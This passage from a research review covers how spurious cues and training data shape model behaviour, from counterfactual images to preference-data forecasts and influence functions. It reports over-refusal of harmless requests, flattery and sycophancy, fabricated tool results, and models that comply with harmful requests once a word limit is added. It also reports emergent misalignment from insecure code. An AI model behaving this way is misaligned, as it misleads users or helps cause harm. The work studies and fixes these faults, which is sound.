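The odds ratio is about 20, and judging by follicle size alone would be right for 82% of the images. A heat map that highlights the follicle can't show whether the model uses the follicle's size or its cells, because both are in the same place.

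Generated counterfactual images can separate the two. A program alters an image step by step until the classifier's prediction changes, using an image generator to keep the result realistic. For the original classifier, the program changed the follicle's size. The researchers then retrained the classifier with CFKD, the most consistent remedy in Delzer and Bender's comparison. In CFKD, a teacher, either a person or a better-informed model, checks whether each altered image belongs to the new class and labels it. After retraining, the program had to change the inner cells to change the prediction, and the classifier's average accuracy over the four groups rose from 65.9% to 83.9%.

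A generated image, like an edited sentence, can differ from the original in more than one way. The choice of generator also affects the result. On one dataset with a planted confounder, CFKD left accuracy at 51.1% with two of the generators tested and raised it to 94.5% with the one the researchers preferred.

Training a model on many images without labels doesn't eliminate shortcuts. Bender, Delzer and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues that used explanations to reveal shortcuts in these unsupervised models. A classifier built on one of them can inherit its shortcuts or add new ones. Bender's team tested this with tissue slides from different hospitals, where the hospital was strongly correlated with the presence of cancer. A network trained from scratch had an average accuracy of 55.3% over the four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. A simple classifier on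 top of UNI, a large pathology model, reached 70.6%. Correcting that classifier with CFKD raised its accuracy to 75.2%, so it had probably still relied partly on the hospital.

### Features inside the model

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) offer an alternative to heat maps by describing a model's activations as features that people can name. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for them and finds it mixed. SAEs have shown promise at finding simple spurious features, and they can help to uncover mislabelled examples, but they often fail on data unlike their training data. In one case, researchers trained an SAE on chat conversations and found a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the same model read web text.

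A name can also be ambiguous in a way that the original data can't resolve. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on texts in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for every doctor could represent the profession or the sex. The model may be choosing a masculine word because of a stereotype if the neuron represents the profession, or expressing what the text says if it represents the sex. Only new examples, such as a female doctor or a man with another job, can show which it represents. The coloured digits posed a similar problem, because two different histories fitted the same data.

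In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) combined both kinds of analysis. They used a model related to the SAE that also estimates how strongly each feature in an image model influences features in later layers. For a given class, they compared one feature's influence on another with how often the two occurred together in images of that class from three collections. They call a feature spurious if its influence is high but it rarely occurs with the class. The method identified graffiti as spurious for freight cars and bird feeders as spurious for hummingbirds, as earlier work had.

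This definition excludes the most ordinary kind of confounder. If the model relies on a cue that is common in all three collections, such as railway tracks under freight cars, the method would class that cue as a legitimate feature. The method may therefore be best at finding uncommon cues that have too much influence. The paper shows results for only two classes, too few to estimate how often the method is right.

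The researchers also tried to remove a shortcut from a classifier for the Waterbirds photographs. They compared the features active on land and water backgrounds and switched off those not common to both. Accuracy on waterbirds in front of land rose from 48% to 71%, compared with 53% and 56% when they did the same with two kinds of SAE. Switching off random features lowered it to 22%. These results are good evidence that the chosen features affected the classifier's decisions. But the researchers had already sorted the training images by background, so the experiment shows that the method can help remove a known shortcut and doesn't test whether it can discover an unknown one.

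### Why start with the data

Data-level analysis shows how often an association occurs and in which examples, but not how a particular model will respond to it. Model-level tests can measure that response, and can also detect a suppressor that an audit of single attributes would miss or a pattern the model learned in earlier training on other data. But these tests require a specific feature to change, and an explanation that highlights half the image leaves too many candidates.

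To confirm with a heat map that a model relies on a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the cue and explaining the score for the class associated with it. Counting cues by label identifies both the images and the class, which is the practical reason to look at the data first. In the example with two hospitals, the analyst would use the count to choose the "ill" score on scans with hospital A's marker. Swapping the markers should affect that score if the model relies on them.

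When the data suggest no pattern to test, the analyst can start from the model's heat maps instead. A cluster of similar heat maps may reveal a watermark that nobody had recorded, and the analyst can then count how often it appears in each class. If it is equally common in all of them, the heat maps may have highlighted it just because it is bright. If it is much more common in one class, the analyst can remove it from some of that class's images and add it to images of other classes.

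## Forecasts from preference data, checked by training

Researchers have tried to forecast from preference data how post-training will change a language model, because tests on the trained model come too late to prevent the training run. Some have then trained models to check the forecasts.

### How a side effect enters the reward

Two answers to the same prompt usually differ in many ways, and the person who chooses one rarely says why. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) compares this to a student choosing Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, but the standard statistical model of preferences treats every difference as an equally plausible reason, including that Brown comes first alphabetically.

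Earlier studies found that raters often favour longer answers. Length can then act as a cue, as bulleted lists did in the example of the careful writers, and a model can earn a higher reward just by writing more. The studies also found that training on human preferences can make models flattering or overconfident.

In post-training, developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let r(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x, and let β be the strength of the penalty. The policy is the set of probabilities with which the model gives each possible answer. If π₀ is the starting policy, the best one is

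π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus tilts the starting policy towards answers with a high reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, split the reward into separate traits:

log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) × Σ log cᵢ(x, y) + K(x)

Here cᵢ is a score for how clearly the answer shows trait i, and K(x) does the rescaling. If raters choose answers that are both accurate and flattering, the sum has a term for each trait, and training increases both.

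Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of its answers, and flattery adds 1 to the reward. With β = 0.5, the tilt multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9, so the model flatters in 45% of its answers. With β = 1, it would flatter in 23%. A trait that the starting model never shows can't appear, because the tilt only multiplies existing probabilities.

The formula describes the best possible policy, which a real training run may not reach. Splitting the reward into a sum also assumes that the traits are independent, but Bhalla and colleagues found that this is often false. For example, when they trained a model to use less bold type, it often used fewer tables and emojis too.

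Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss is the same logistic loss that produces gradient starvation in classifiers, with the margin

m = β × [ln(π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))]

The model can therefore lower its loss by becoming more likely to show any trait that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, whether or not the raters cared about it.

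### What raters choose

A developer can check for length by counting words, but other traits are harder to anticipate. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that needs no list of suspects:

1. Compute an embedding of each answer and subtract one from the other, so that the result describes how the two answers differ. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It has only 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair.
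2. Have a language model describe each feature from five pairs in which it is strong. A second language model then uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and the method keeps the feature only if these labels match its activity better than chance.
3. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, while holding the difference in word count constant.

The third step uses a logistic regression:

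P(A chosen) = sigmoid(a + b × z + g × ℓ)

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in length, and a, b and g are fitted to the data. Without the length term, features that mostly reflect length appear among the preferences.

The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics. These are some of the results:

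| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Complies with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
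| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

Some preferences conflict between datasets. Annotators for HH-RLHF preferred answers that refused unethical requests, while visitors to LMArena, a website for comparing chatbots, voted against refusals. Reddit and LMArena users favored answers with jokes, but HH-RLHF annotators disfavored them. Developers often mix such datasets, so some of these preferences may cancel out or have unexpected effects.

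The annotators apparently rejected answers that mentioned sustainability because those answers went off topic. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A model trained on their choices might still avoid sustainability when a user asks about it.

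The features capture much of, but not all, what predicts people's choices. On average they predicted the chosen answer with an AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. When annotators explained their choices in writing, their explanations matched at least one active feature in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The way developers generate the answers limits what they can learn from a preference dataset. PRISM took its answers from 21 language models, and these differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to engage with the question. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, so its pairs differ more in content. If both answers in every pair were equally formal, developers couldn't tell from the choices whether people prefer formality. They can check for this lack of variation before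 paying anyone to compare the answers.

### Relabelling the votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues tested whether the votes against refusals affected a trained model by training a reward model on the LMArena data and measuring it on RewardBench 2. It picked the right answer on 8.9% of the benchmark's safety questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on the safety questions, with no significant change on the rest of the benchmark.

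This is good evidence that those pairs influenced the reward. However, part of the gain could come from a simple preference for refusals, because Ravuru and Srivastava found with UNMASK that refusing is strongly associated with being the better answer in the safety part of this benchmark. The researchers also measured only the reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how an assistant trained with it would respond to users.

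The same votes affect public rankings of chatbots. When the researchers recalculated LMArena's ratings with the relabelled pairs, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### From answer pairs to a forecast

Bhalla and colleagues, working at the company Goodfire, used similar features to forecast what an assistant would learn, then trained it and compared. Their main dataset was Dolci, a public collection of about 260,000 preference pairs from the research institute Ai2. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on Dolci's example answers, and trained a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on the resulting model's activations. Their method for making a forecast has six steps:

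1. Run the chosen and rejected answers through the model and record how often each feature is active in each answer.
2. Group features that tend to be active together. This produced 814 feature clusters, each meant to represent a broader concept such as refusing.
3. Sort the answer pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either answer. This step ignores which answer was chosen, so it can't create the difference that the next steps look for.
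4. Score every pair on every concept. A feature counts +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the words or word fragments in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The score is the average over the features in the cluster.
5. For each group and concept, subtract the average score outside the group from the average inside it.
6. Repeat the fifth step separately on the even-numbered and odd-numbered rows, and keep the result only if both halves give the same sign.

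For example, suppose a refusal concept has an average score of −0.30 among requests about weapons and +0.02 elsewhere. The difference is −0.32, so the raters favoured compliance more for weapons requests than in the rest of the data. This comparison matters because chosen answers may be longer in general, and longer answers give more features a chance to become active.

The split-half check is weak on its own, because a concept with no real link to a group will have the same sign in both halves about half the time. With 814 concepts and 512 groups there are 416,768 combinations, so some 200,000 could pass by chance alone. To reduce these false positives, the method also ranks results by the smaller of the two halves' effects and leaves out the smallest feature clusters. Near-identical examples can still fall into both halves.

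A second version of the method starts from the prompts. It groups prompt features into topics and checks whether the chosen and rejected answers differ unusually on prompts about each topic. This can reveal, for instance, whether raters favour refusals only of dangerous requests or of harmless ones too, which an average over the whole dataset would not show.

### The forecast and the trained model

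The researchers then trained the model on Dolci's preference pairs with DPO. They had it answer prompts from the dataset before and after this training, and measured how much each feature cluster changed. The forecast from the answer features explained 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9), while the version that starts from the prompts explained 58%. They attribute the lower figure to many prompt topics being rare, each often making up only about 0.1% of the data.

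One forecast was that the model would refuse fewer harmful requests, because some chosen answers complied with such requests while the rejected ones refused. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world and find a drug dealer. The chosen answer plays along. After DPO, the safety score of Llama-3.1-8B, an average over several benchmarks, fell from 0.849 to 0.758. The rate of harmful answers also rose in three other models:

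| Model | Harmful answers before DPO | After DPO | After DPO without the suspect 5% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% |

Tulu 3 was trained on a different preference dataset, so the problem isn't unique to Dolci. For the last column, the researchers removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer was most clearly a refusal and the chosen answer most clearly was not. Removing them prevented the increase in all four models, which is strong evidence that those pairs caused much of it.

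The models also became more willing to answer harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 88.8% of them before DPO and 98.8% after DPO on the full data, and it still complied with 96.0% when trained without the suspect pairs. Training on the full data therefore made the model less likely to refuse in general, which was an improvement for harmless requests and a fault for others.

Ai2 (2026), which built both Dolci and the OLMo models, confirms the loss of safety but is more cautious about the cause, saying that Goodfire traced part of the loss to examples in Dolci. Ai2 also describes the loss as a known problem that researchers already had tests for, so it was easier to predict than a problem nobody suspected. Ai2's account relies on Goodfire's experiments and interviews with Goodfire's researchers, so it isn't an independent replication. Ai2 explains that outsiders could do the work because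 it publishes the individual answer pairs, the models saved between training stages and the training recipes.

### Unexpected habits

Four narrower forecasts are a better test of whether the method can find something new. The version that starts from prompts flagged four habits that DPO might strengthen. The researchers tested each with 100 prompts:

| Habit | Before DPO | After DPO | After DPO without suspect pairs |
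|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a benchmark from a description | 8% | 25% | 28% |
| Giving dead links on sensitive topics | 37 links | 412 links | 354 links |
| Using the conventions of a crude kind of fan fiction | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Praising users for nonsensical physics questions | 1.32 | 2.18 | not tested |

A language model judge gave the scores in the last two rows. All four habits became stronger, as forecast. The oddest is fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas that kills the fish. Goodfire points out that nobody would think to test for it. Flattery can also be confined to one topic. In the physics case, scores on general tests of sycophancy hardly changed, but the model began to praise people who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics.

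But removing the suspect pairs barely helped. The researchers removed 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained a web address, and the model still produced nearly ten times as many dead links as before DPO. The forecasts were right about the habits, but the experiments don't show that the flagged pairs were the main cause. Goodfire says the method can trace each behaviour back to the data responsible, but the retraining results support this for safety and not for these habits.

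Bhalla and colleagues suggest two explanations. First, the example answers used before DPO contained much more of the same fan fiction, so the model may already have had the tendency, and other preference pairs could have strengthened it. Second, the traits may overlap with broader ones. For example, a model that learns from thousands of ordinary pairs to sound authoritative may add links whether or not it has seen links in similar answers.

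They also tried changing the reward itself by subtracting a score s for the unwanted trait, multiplied by a chosen strength λ:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ × s(x, y)

For physics, the strongest setting reduced the praise score from 2.18 to 1.80, still above the original 1.32. The approach worked much better for safety. With the sign reversed to reward refusals, the share of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell to 4.0%, but the model then complied with only 84.4% of harmless requests.

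### What an R² of 0.9 measures

A forecast can have an R² of 0.9 and still miss most of the changes that training causes, because a few large changes can dominate the figure. Suppose that training changes 100 concepts. Ten that concern formatting each rise by 10 units, while 45 others rise by 1 and another 45 fall by 1. A forecast that gets the formatting exactly right and predicts no change in anything else has an R² of 0.91, even though it contains no information about the other 90 concepts, which could easily include a rare but dangerous habit.

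The forecast is also close to what DPO directly optimises. If a feature is more common in chosen answers, DPO tends to make it more common in the model's answers too. Comparing the method with a simple forecast based on length and formatting would show how much the thousands of features add.

The before-and-after answers were to prompts from Dolci itself, so the R² shows only that the model picked up the differences on familiar prompts. The safety benchmarks and the tests of narrow habits used other prompts, so they are more informative about whether the model would behave the same way elsewhere.

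The forecast and the measured change also use the same features, so they can agree perfectly even if a feature's label is wrong. For example, a feature labelled "refusal" might respond to apologetic phrases instead. R² measures only how well the forecast matches the change, so the labels need separate tests, such as counting actual refusals.

### Planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues also planted traits in the data so that they would know the cause of any change. The five traits were frequent use of the word "goblin", cheerfulness, avoiding conflict, formality and overconfidence. For each one, a language model rewrote about 5% of the example answers to display that trait. The model also wrote new answers for about 5% of the preference pairs (13,680 pairs), so that the chosen answer had the trait and the rejected one did not.

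This was enough to teach the model every trait. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to a set of unrelated benchmark questions. A small share of the data can therefore have a large effect if it consistently rewards one trait.

The researchers had to alter the example answers as well as the preference pairs. They report that a model that hardly ever showed a trait before rarely learns it from preferences alone, except under training settings that damage its other abilities. This fits the formula for the tilted policy, in which a trait that starts with a probability near zero stays rare unless the tilt is very strong.

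They then repeated the preference training with four countermeasures. The first subtracted a score for the trait from the reward, as above. The second shifted the model's activations towards the trait during training, so that the model had less to learn. The third added an instruction to the prompt that asked for the trait, such as telling the model to use the word "goblin", so that the model could learn the trait as a response to the instruction rather than a habit for every answer. These three made the traits much less frequent. The fourth left out individual words that showed the trait, and it worked less well for diffuse traits such as overconfidence, which are not tied to particular words.

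The experiment is better evidence about removing a known trait than about discovering an unknown one. Goodfire says its method identified the goblins, but Bhalla and colleagues describe building the detector for each trait from examples written to show that trait. A stricter test would have one team plant the traits and another look for them without knowing what they were.

### Forecasting values

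In July 2026, another team tried a harder forecast. They wanted to predict from the training data how training would change the values a model expresses in its answers to new questions. They call their results somewhat inconclusive.

Their measure ranked 265 values, such as intellectual property rights, luxury and goal orientation. It used 43,960 questions, each of which required a trade-off between two values. For each question, a language model had written sample answers ranging from 0, strongly opposed to a value, to 6, strongly in favour of it. A judge, also a language model, compared the tested model's answer with these samples and placed it on both scales. The value with the higher position won. The team then converted the wins into a score s for each value, in much the same way as chess ratings, by assuming that

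P(value i beats value j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The team tracked these scores through the training of Ai2's Olmo 3. Scores for values related to safety rose when the model trained on example answers and fell when it trained on preference pairs. This result, from a different test, supports the finding of Bhalla and colleagues that DPO on Dolci made models less safe.

The ranking was confounded by refusals, and much of what looked like 265 separate values was a single tendency to refuse or comply. For many values, the sample answers with the top score of 6 were refusals. A model could show strong respect for intellectual property, for example, by refusing to help copy a protected work. If a model refuses more often, it therefore scores higher on all these values, even if its views on property, childhood or trauma haven't changed. For each value, the team calculated the share of top-scoring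 sample answers that were refusals and compared it with the rankings of twelve leading models. High-refusal values tended to fall near the top of the rankings for Claude models and near the bottom for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

This makes the forecasts look better than they are, because predicting only that a model will refuse less is enough to predict a fall in dozens of values correctly. When the team wrote new questions and sample answers that avoided refusals, changes in the values still tended to follow the old refusal pattern, though less closely. The values probably share a broader factor related to safety that remains even without refusals.

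To make a forecast, the team represented each training example as a list of numbers showing the direction in which it might push the model. They represented each value in the same way, using the sample answers. The forecast for a value was the average match between its numbers and those of the training examples:

forecast(v) = average over examples d of (g_d · v)

Here g_d represents the example, v represents the value, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The team compared three sources for these numbers: the model's gradients, its activations and the embeddings of a separate text model. They judged each forecast by whether it ranked the 265 changes in the right order. Most forecasts did better than chance. Activations worked best for preference data and text embeddings for example answers. Using only 1% of a dataset gave similar forecasts, so the relevant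 signal must have been spread throughout the data.

Text embeddings failed to predict how training on a dataset of buggy code would change a model. The trained model put less weight on some safety-related values, although the examples contained only ordinary programming requests and faulty programs. Embeddings record what a text is about, which is the same whether or not the code has a bug. The forecast from the model's own activations was moderately accurate. A likely reason is that the model represents the code as faulty or careless and associates this with other kinds of bad behaviour, but one dataset is little evidence for that.

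Any forecast based on the difference between chosen and rejected answers can fail in another way. In the part of HH-RLHF meant to teach harmlessness, the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the team's method predicted that training would make the model safer, but Olmo became less safe. The chosen answers were still much less safe than those Olmo would have written, and training apparently made Olmo's answers more like them. The method of Bhalla and colleagues also compares only the two answers in each pair, so it could make the same mistake on data from a weaker or less careful model.

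The starting model affected the result in a second experiment. The team trained Olmo on 16,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with the chosen and rejected labels swapped. The swap reversed the differences between chosen and rejected answers without changing their size, but the swapped labels, which favoured refusals, changed the model's values more than the original labels did. Olmo had already learned to refuse dangerous requests, and strengthening this behaviour was apparently easier than weakening it.

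## Tracing a behaviour back to its training data

Developers often notice a habit only once a model is in use, and must then look for its cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI traced this to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had accidentally rewarded such metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of goblin mentions. It therefore mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often per answer as other modes did.

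A count like this works only if someone has recorded the right label, in this case the personality. Without that label, researchers can use training data attribution, which scores each training example by how much it seems to have contributed to a behaviour.

### Influence functions

The most direct test is to delete one example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write the influence of a training example z on a behaviour f as

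influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, f is a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a refusal, and L(z, θ) is the loss on the example. The formula combines three things:

- −∇L(z, θ) is the direction in which extra training on the example would push the weights.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Its inverse reduces the push in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the other examples resist a change there.
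- ∇f(θ) is how much the behaviour changes as the weights move.

A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would strengthen the behaviour.

Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, which is its prediction of an answer's length. It trains on 100 answers with the loss ½(θ − length)², so the best prediction is their average, say 200 words. One of the answers has 1,200 words. The gradient of its loss is 200 − 1,200 = −1,000, H is 1, and f is the prediction itself, so the influence is 1,000. Each answer has a weight of 1/100 in the average loss, so deleting this one should lower the prediction by 10 words, which is close to the exact figure of 10.1.

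The estimate is much less reliable for neural networks. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that networks usually violate this assumption, and that the standard fixes make the formula estimate something other than the effect of deletion. The Hessian is also far too large to compute, since for a model with 7 billion weights it would have 49 billion billion entries. A common method, EK-FAC, approximates it using smaller matrices for each layer. The crudest option ignores curvature and compares only gradients, as one version of the value forecasts did.

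Even an exact score can miss the cause if examples duplicate each other. If a model learns the same phrase from 50 examples, deleting any one of them barely changes its behaviour, so all 50 may get low scores.

### Whether the top examples contain the cause

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small language models that they trained from scratch. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on all the text and another on the text without the sentences that had the property. They looked only at test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, because the first model had presumably learned to answer these from the removed sentences. For each item, they checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores had the property.

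With the best method, 86% of the top sentences had the property for constructions like "there are few cars", but only 30% did for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself". For facts the share was at most 35%. A plain keyword search did better on reflexives, and all of its top ten sentences had the property. When the test item was a fact linking two things, such as Paris and France, about two thirds of the top sentences from Wikipedia mentioned only one of them.

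Some of these apparent misses may be real causes. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Sindlinger et al., 2026) tested this by retraining, and found that removing the most influential sentences that lacked the construction lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. The retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, which helps explain why many studies rank examples without checking the ranking this way. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes another check, testing whether the scores predict the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data.

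Luo and colleagues studied a more chatbot-like behaviour, declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open models, ranked the training examples by influence, and selected 2.5% of them from either end of the ranking. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers worked much better. Changing the answers to refusals made the models decline more often, and changing them to compliant answers made the models decline less often. Rewriting random examples had smaller effects.

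However, rewriting answers also teaches the model something new, so its success shows that the selected prompts are good places to intervene without showing that their original answers caused the behaviour. Selection also mattered less in some tests than in others. On one benchmark of harmful requests, OLMo 2 7B had a safety score of 0.792. Rewriting the answers in the top-ranked examples so that they complied lowered the score to 0.334, and doing the same to random examples lowered it almost as much, to 0.346.

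### Cheaper scores from activations

Influence functions usually measure the effect on one particular answer, so they tend to pick out training examples that share its words. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer with a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as malice. The score estimates how much each training example strengthens that trait.

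They also derived two shortcuts. If we ignore curvature and assume that a change in the weights shifts activations in the same way for every input, the score depends only on how far training on an example would move the activations towards the trait. Comparing the example's answer with the one the model would have given itself approximates this:

projection difference = v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

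vector filter = v · a(training answer)

Here v is the direction for the trait and a is the activation. The vector filter is faster because it doesn't need to generate the model's own answers, but it can give a high score to an example that teaches the model nothing new. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

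Kowal and colleagues tested the rankings by fine-tuning models on mixtures of ordinary and bad answers, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the malice, and Concept Influence did this better than ordinary influence functions. For insecure code, they report a malice score of about 1% after training on the full dataset and about 10% after training on only the most influential examples. The methods that need less compute did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on a dataset of faulty maths answers.

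The same paper includes a test on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations written by volunteers. Fine-tuning on all of it raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on just the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but a malice score of 0.8. The lower malice score may come partly from training on less data, because a model that trains less usually stays closer to its starting point.

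Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, also from 2026, applies a similar idea to preference data and to a fault nobody had planted. After preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with harmful requests if they also contained a formatting instruction. For example, it always refused to write false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the request included a 50-word limit. Before preference training, it refused both versions.

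Goodfire collected 150 such prompts and, for each one, subtracted the activations for the earlier model's refusal from those for the later model's harmful answer. They used the average difference as the probe. For each of 378,000 training pairs, they then subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one, and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the probe. In the top pairs, the chosen answer complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected answer refused.

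Removing the top 30,000 pairs and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%, more than removing pairs selected at random, by a language-model judge or by a gradient method. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%. Goodfire takes this as a sign that many pairs were mislabelled, but swapping also adds new examples that favour refusal, so it should have a stronger effect than removal even if the labels were correct.

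Twenty language models had written the answers, so the model behind each answer was a possible confounder. Goodfire got the largest reduction, 84%, by dropping every pair with an answer from any of the four models that contributed most to the problem. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because if all 20 models had written equal numbers of answers, this step would have removed over a third of the pairs, far more than 30,000.

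### Behaviours in the wrong place

These methods must start from a known behaviour. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built one tool to find behaviours and another to trace them to the training data. They suspected that many faults arise because developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one skill. If the examples in a coding chunk happen to use unusually formal language, a model may learn to respond to formal language with code.

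Their search tool, SURF, looks for ordinary behaviour in the wrong place, such as contradicting a user who is right:

1. The researcher describes the fault in words. The tool also has a list of prompt attributes, such as "is about cars", which a language model extracted from real training prompts.
2. A language model writes several hundred prompts, each combining up to five attributes.
3. The model under test answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the fault.
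4. The tool keeps the highest-scoring prompts and draws their attributes more often in the next round. It repeats this for up to 20 rounds.

Murray and colleagues ran SURF on Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1 and found misplaced behaviour in all of them. Newer models have since replaced these. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied: "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." They also tried a similar sum in many wordings, 20 times each:

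| Question to Claude Haiku 4.5 | Replies that said no |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Does 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |

They could see no clear pattern in the wording. The fault suggests that some feature of the question triggers a habit of contradicting the user, but outsiders can't check this because Claude's training data are not public.

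SURF searches for the worst prompts, so its success rates don't show how often users meet such faults. But when the researchers reworded the prompts and sampled many new answers, most types of fault still appeared in tens of per cent of those answers. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives in its app, made the faults in Claude models much rarer.

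### Matching faults to data in Tulu 3

Murray and colleagues then searched Tulu 3's public training data for causes. Their tool, TURF, uses a language model to describe ten attributes of every training prompt and ten of every answer. Given a faulty answer, it identifies the attribute most responsible for the fault, such as "provides extensive code", and finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the data. It then counts the attributes of the prompts paired with those answers, and reports the most common one that also occurs in the prompt that triggered the fault.

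| Feature of the prompt | Tulu 3's reply | What the training data contain |
|---|---|---|
| Formal words such as "elucidate" | Writes code that nobody asked for | About 2,000 uses of "elucidate", 85% of them in one coding dataset |
| Formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language | Invents results from sympy, a maths program it can't run | A maths dataset with LaTeX in 23% of prompts and sympy in 65% of answers |
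| Asks who made another AI model | Names Ai2, its own maker | 220 prompts about Tulu's own identity |
| Mentions the iPhone 13 | Refuses harmless questions | Several refusals to give technical details of the phone |
| "When did Benjamin Franklin invent the lightning rod?" | Denies that he did | About 250 corrections of false claims, such as James Watt inventing the airplane |

A simple keyword search was enough to find the refusals about the iPhone. Some of the faults also affected benchmark scores. Adding LaTeX to maths problems without changing their meaning increased the use of sympy by 50% and lowered accuracy.

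TURF counts how often a prompt attribute accompanies the behaviour but does not compare this with how often the attribute occurs elsewhere. An attribute shared by most prompts, such as "asks for an explanation", would therefore score high for almost any behaviour. An odds ratio would correct for this.

Murray and colleagues tested two of the suspected causes by retraining the model. To study why it denied true claims about inventions, they varied the number of training examples that correct false claims and the number that confirm true ones. Removing corrections or adding confirmations made the model deny fewer true claims, and it still rejected more than 90% of the false ones. Removing the wider dataset of about 11,000 examples that teach the model to push back also lowered the rate of denials, so examples on other subjects had contributed too.

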